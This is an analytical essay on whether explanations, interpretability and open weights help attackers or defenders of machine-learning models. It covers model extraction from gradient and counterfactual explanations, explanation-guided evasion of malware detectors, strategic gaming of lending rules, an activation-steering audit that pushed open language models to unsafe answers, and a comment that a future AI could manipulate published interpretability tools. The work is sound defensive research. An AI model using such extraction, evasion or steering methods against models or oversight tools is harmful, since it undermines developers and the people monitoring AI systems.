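A learned model's parameters are the closest thing it has to a key, but they are hard to replace, and every answer the model gives reveals a little about them. Retraining may not help, because attacks can transfer between separately trained networks, as nearly all of them did in one of Stevinson and colleagues' toy settings. The reserve of decision trees that Hsu and colleagues proposed is more like a set of keys, because the operator can switch trees without retraining. Certified robustness satisfies the principle completely,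 because no attack within the budget works, whatever the attacker knows.

For other models, the principle is most useful as a rule for testing. Several defences based on sparse activations looked strong until researchers designed attacks specifically for them, so a developer should assume during testing that attackers know the design. The developer doesn't have to publish the model, and secrecy can still slow an attacker down, but the developer shouldn't rely on it.

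An attacker who has the parameters can follow gradients without understanding the model, so it isn't obvious what legibility adds. It could make the search less work, or help the attacker build a substitute whose weaknesses carry over to a closed model. It could also help the attacker learn what a feature means, which matters when the attack has to change something real, such as a working program. McFadden and colleagues call this the inverse mapping problem. A gradient may show that switching off one of a malware detector's 10,000 features would fool it, but the malware's author needs to know what that feature is and whether the program would still run without it.

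### Copying a model from its explanations

Explanations matter most to an attacker when the model is closed, because they may reveal what the developer withheld. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations that show the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature. For a linear model with score $w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so a single explanation reveals all the weights.

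They proved that a network with one hidden layer is nearly as exposed. Take the network

$$f(x) = 2\max(x_1, 0) + 3\max(x_2, 0).$$

At $(1, -1)$ only the first unit is on, and the gradient is $(2, 0)$. At $(1, 1)$ both are on, and the gradient is $(2, 3)$. The difference, $(0, 3)$, is the second unit's contribution. An attacker can therefore search along a line for places where the gradient jumps and recover one unit at each jump, up to its sign. Determining the sign takes more queries. With $h$ hidden units, the whole procedure needs on the order of $h \log h$ queries, however many input features there are. It assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'.

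For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. The table shows roughly how many queries this took.

| Model | Outputs only | Outputs and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, MNIST digits | 784 | 1 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1,000 | 10 |
| Same design, CIFAR-10 photos | 10,000 | 100 |

For two larger CIFAR-10 networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference. So explanations helped attackers most with the simplest models, which are also the easiest for people to read.

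The comparison slightly exaggerates what explanations reveal, because each gradient for an MNIST image contains 784 numbers. An attacker without explanations can estimate the same gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the output, so explanations mainly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. That reduction can still determine whether an attack succeeds if a service limits each customer's queries. For example, a limit of 20 queries would protect the single-layer model from someone who saw only its outputs, but not from someone who saw one gradient.

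Explanations for the public rarely take the form of gradients. A rejected loan applicant may instead receive a counterfactual explanation, a small change that would have reversed the decision. If the model is linear and the change is the smallest possible in $\ell_2$ distance, the change is parallel to the weight vector and ends at the decision boundary, so a single explanation reveals the entire boundary. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) develops a theory of how an attacker can rebuild other kinds of model from these explanations.

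Quoting a rule to explain a decision can also reveal much of the model. Suppose a lender uses ten yes-or-no features and refuses anyone with "income below $5,000". Quoting that rule to one applicant reveals the decision for 512 of the 1,024 possible profiles. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose adding conditions that the applicant also meets, such as "and aged 20 or under". The longer statement is still true of the model, but with three extra conditions it covers only 64 profiles. Their method chooses conditions so that the explanation covers as few past cases as possible, and it reuses an old explanation whenever one fits.

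Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets against an attacker with 2,000 queries. The padded rules always revealed less than the original ones, and in some tests the attacker's copy was hardly better than one made without explanations. The protection was less clear on one dataset. LIME, a popular alternative, fits a simple model to the original model's answers near one input. Its explanations sometimes protected the model slightly better after about 1,000 queries, but only because they were partly wrong.

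Padding can also mislead honest applicants. Someone who reads "income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under" may reasonably expect a different answer after their next birthday, but they will still be refused. The explanation is faithful in the sense that everyone it describes is refused, but it no longer shows which condition matters.

### Explanations that guide an attack

A copy of the model lets an attacker practise in private, but an explanation can also help directly by showing which features to change. *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) describes explanations as a potential side channel, an unintended source of information about a system.

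Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, examined successful attacks on malware and image classifiers. They found that, on average, 36% of the altered features had worked against the attack by pushing the model towards its original answer. An attacker who used explanations to avoid such changes could therefore make each change more effective, and Amich and Eshete tried this in a case study. They altered lists of features, however, without checking whether a working program could have those features. The explanation tools they used need only a model's outputs, so an attacker can run them without the developer's help.

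A more recent attack often succeeded, but it is unclear how much the explanations helped. Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, attacked a detector that reads a Windows program as a sequence of function calls. They changed the calls that contributed most to a malicious verdict. On average, this fooled a detector trained on a small dataset 88% to 91% of the time and one trained on a larger dataset 62% to 70% of the time, depending on how many rounds of changes they allowed. However, they already had the detector's parameters and did not test unguided changes for comparison. The detector read only 16 calls per program, so unguided changes might have worked nearly as well. In the larger test, the explanations also provided nothing the attack could use for more than a quarter of the samples.

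Some explanations leak information about people as well as models. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that gradient-based explanations can help an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) found that training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, made such attacks much less successful while preserving accuracy. It is still unclear whether the explanations remained useful.

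### When people guess at a secret rule

A separate line of research in economics and machine learning studies people who change their own features to get a better decision. Its usual example is people gaming a bank's rule. Many of these people deserve to pass, unlike malware.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compared a bank that publishes its rule $f$ with one that keeps it secret. In the second case, applicants learn a guess $\hat f$ from other people's results and respond to that. Let $\operatorname{err}(f, \hat f)$ be the bank's error rate when it uses $f$ and applicants respond to $\hat f$. The price of opacity is

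$$\operatorname{err}(f, \hat f) - \operatorname{err}(f, f).$$

A positive price means that secrecy makes the bank less accurate.

Suppose that applicants with a score of 8 or more are creditworthy, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points and will do so if they expect it to get them a loan. The bank anticipates this and sets the bar at 10. If applicants know the bar, everyone from 8 to 10 raises their score to 10, and the bank gets every case right. If they instead believe the bar is 9.5, those between 8 and 9.5 raise their scores only to 9.5 and are rejected. Those between 9.5 and 10 think they already pass, so they do nothing and are rejected too. The applicants are wrong only about scores between 9.5 and 10, but the bank rejects every creditworthy applicant who started below 10.

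Overestimating the bar does less damage. If applicants think the bar is 10.5, those between 8 and 8.5 give up, while everyone from 8.5 to 10.5 makes more effort than necessary and gets the loan.

Secrecy can also correct some of the bank's mistakes, for instance by stopping an unqualified applicant from reaching the bar. But it cannot correct more mistakes than the published rule would have made. If secrecy changes the outcome for a share $P(E)$ of applicants, it follows that

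$$\text{price of opacity} \ge P(E) - 2\operatorname{err}(f, f).$$

For example, if the published rule would be wrong 5% of the time and secrecy changes 20% of outcomes, the bank's error rate rises by at least 10 percentage points.

Ghalme and colleagues then simulated gaming on 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. The added error from hiding the rule was about 9% when applicants had seen only a few past decisions and about 4% when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the lender refused about half of those it would have correctly approved under a published rule. Applicants with few contacts on the platform were especially disadvantaged. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which groups with unequal access to past decisions received unfair outcomes.

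The simulation doesn't show that publishing is always better. The bank used a rule designed for applicants who know it, which is a poor choice if they don't. An ordinary classifier was 84% accurate when no applicants tried to game it, and the published rule was about as accurate when they did. So a bank whose applicants never tried to game a secret rule would have gained little from publishing. Keeping the rule secret can even reduce errors. The simulation also measured accuracy against the platform's own risk scores, not records of who repaid.

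Much therefore depends on whether secrecy stops people from gaming the rule or only makes them worse at it. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, assume that secrecy stops gaming and calculate how much the designer loses through transparency. Ghalme and colleagues assume that people still game a secret rule, but less well, and cite a German project in which members of the public donated data to reverse-engineer a secret credit score.

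Publishing a rule can also change what people invest in. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, model a firm that hires on two features. One, such as training, makes workers more productive and costs talented applicants less to acquire. The other merely happens to be more common among talented applicants, and anyone can fake it almost for free. The argument has four steps:

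1. While the rule is secret, applicants don't know what the second feature is and can't fake it.
2. Talented applicants already stand out on that feature, so they have little reason to train.
3. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone fakes the second feature and it becomes useless.
4. Talented applicants now have to train more to stand out. If training is much cheaper for them, the firm can identify them again. If it is only slightly cheaper, both groups train and the firm may gain from a more productive workforce.

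The firm can therefore benefit from publishing even when the feature it loses was a good predictor. When the firm prefers to publish, applicants usually prefer secrecy because they pay for the extra training, although both can gain under some conditions. These results are theoretical, and Wang and colleagues did not test them on real hiring decisions.

Neither model fits malware well. A malware author has no harmless way to pursue the same goal, so publishing a detector's rules cannot turn evasion into something useful. The makers of legitimate apps that the detector wrongly blocks are more like the creditworthy applicants, because they need to see the problem to fix it.

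### The case for a defender's advantage

Researchers have also used interpretability findings to guide attacks on language models. Whether interpretability still helps defenders more than attackers depends on who can act on a finding first and how much extra work that takes.

Marius Hobbhahn, in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, borrows the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. Creating a dangerous virus to study it favours attackers, because the virus then certainly exists, while a vaccine may never work. Better ventilation or a vaccine against a whole family of viruses favours defenders, because neither requires creating a new danger. Hobbhahn argues that interpretability is more like ventilation, because its tools work on existing models, can be used before release, and often carry over from one kind of network to others. If developers discover with these tools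 that a model is dangerous, they can respond at once, for example by shutting it down, whereas using the same knowledge to build a more capable model takes further work.

Hobbhahn also says there are exceptions where understanding one specific phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage, or where the advantage disappears because researchers learn enough to improve a system without knowing why it improved. In such cases, Hobbhahn suggests sharing results with a selected group. One commenter objects that a future AI trained on the whole internet would know how any published tool works and might manipulate it, so the best tools should stay offline.

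Hobbhahn compares making AI safer with making it more capable, and that argument doesn't fully apply to attacks on a model's inputs. An attacker who learns of a weak component can try to exploit it immediately, while the defender has to repair it and check that nothing else broke. The defender's main advantage is time, since a developer can study a model for months before anyone else has access. The developer loses that advantage by publishing a weakness before fixing it.

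There is one measured case in which knowing which components matter made a defence cheaper. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations instead of its text, spends about two-thirds of its computation on finding the disturbances. In July 2026, He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduced this cost for language models used as classifiers. They built a smaller substitute from the neurons that mattered most, attacked that, and used the resulting disturbance to train the full model. Each neuron's importance was the sum, over a small set of ordinary examples, of

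$$\left|\text{activation} \times \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\,\text{activation}}\right|.$$

A neuron with an activation of 5 and a slope of 0.01 barely affects the loss and scores 0.05. Another with an activation of 0.5 and a slope of 2 scores 1, so the substitute keeps it in preference to the first.

Removing a quarter of the neurons in this way cut the computation per training step by about 20% and left the attacks effective against the full model, whereas careless pruning had made them much weaker. He and colleagues also trained only a small correction to the model's activations instead of retraining the whole model. The correction had to cover several tokens at the end of the prompt, because a disturbance at an earlier token could otherwise reach the last one through the attention layers. Together, the two changes cut computation by 29.6% on average but reduced robustness moderately.

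An attacker with the weights could use the same shortcut. But it probably helps the defender more, because a defender has to generate new attacks throughout training, while an attacker may need only one that works. The method also ranks neurons automatically, without anyone needing to know what they do, so it provides much more evidence about the value of locating a circuit than about the value of having one that people can understand.

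Audits are another defensive use. *Breaking Bad* reports an audit that steered the internal activations of eight open-weight language models towards unsafe behaviour. One version of Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers up to 91% of the time, while GPT-oss-120B withstood both methods tested. A developer could use such a test to find a weak model before releasing it. After release, anyone with the weights can use the same test to attack the model, and *Breaking Bad* acknowledges this risk.

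### Who gains under four release policies

A feature dictionary is a list of the internal features that a sparse autoencoder has found in a model, usually with a description of each. Of the four policies below, publishing a feature dictionary makes the model most legible. "Measured" means someone has tested the effect on at least some models, often small ones.

| Policy | What attackers gain | What overseers gain |
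|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Answers they can use to train a substitute (measured) | The developer can inspect the model, but outsiders can only test its answers (argument) |
| Explanations shown to users | Faster copying (measured) and better-chosen changes (mostly argument) | Users can check and contest decisions (argument) |
| Open weights | Exact gradients, unlimited private attempts and the ability to alter the model (measured) | Outsiders can audit the model's internals (measured) |
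| Open weights and feature dictionaries | Less work to find meaningful targets (argument) | Less work to audit and monitor the model (argument) |

Keeping a model closed protects it less if attackers can build a good substitute, as McFadden and colleagues did for malware detectors. Secrecy is probably more useful for a large language model, which is harder to copy and which an attacker could tamper with directly if it were open.

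Adding explanations to a closed model gives attackers the clearest measured help, at least for small models. It is harder to say whether the benefit to users outweighs this, because the copying experiments counted queries and did not measure how often an explanation helped someone correct a mistake. A lender may have to explain its decisions anyway, since US law entitles rejected credit applicants to a specific reason.

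Once a model's weights are public, showing explanations to users gives an attacker almost nothing new, because anyone can compute them. Releasing the weights matters more, because it lets the attacker make unlimited attempts without the developer noticing and also edit the model, which current defences do little to prevent. Outside auditors gain the same access, but there is no common scale for comparing what they find with the harm attackers do.

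If a model's weights are already public, publishing a feature dictionary as well can save an attacker at most the work of producing one. That work may be considerable for a large model, and auditors with small budgets would be spared it too. Nobody seems to have measured how much a dictionary speeds up either side. One could give two teams of testers the same open model, give only one team the dictionary, and compare how long each takes to find a weakness and how long each takes to fix it.

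The policies also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. A developer who finds that its explanations reveal too much can shorten them or limit queries the same day, but it can't recall weights or a dictionary that others have already downloaded.
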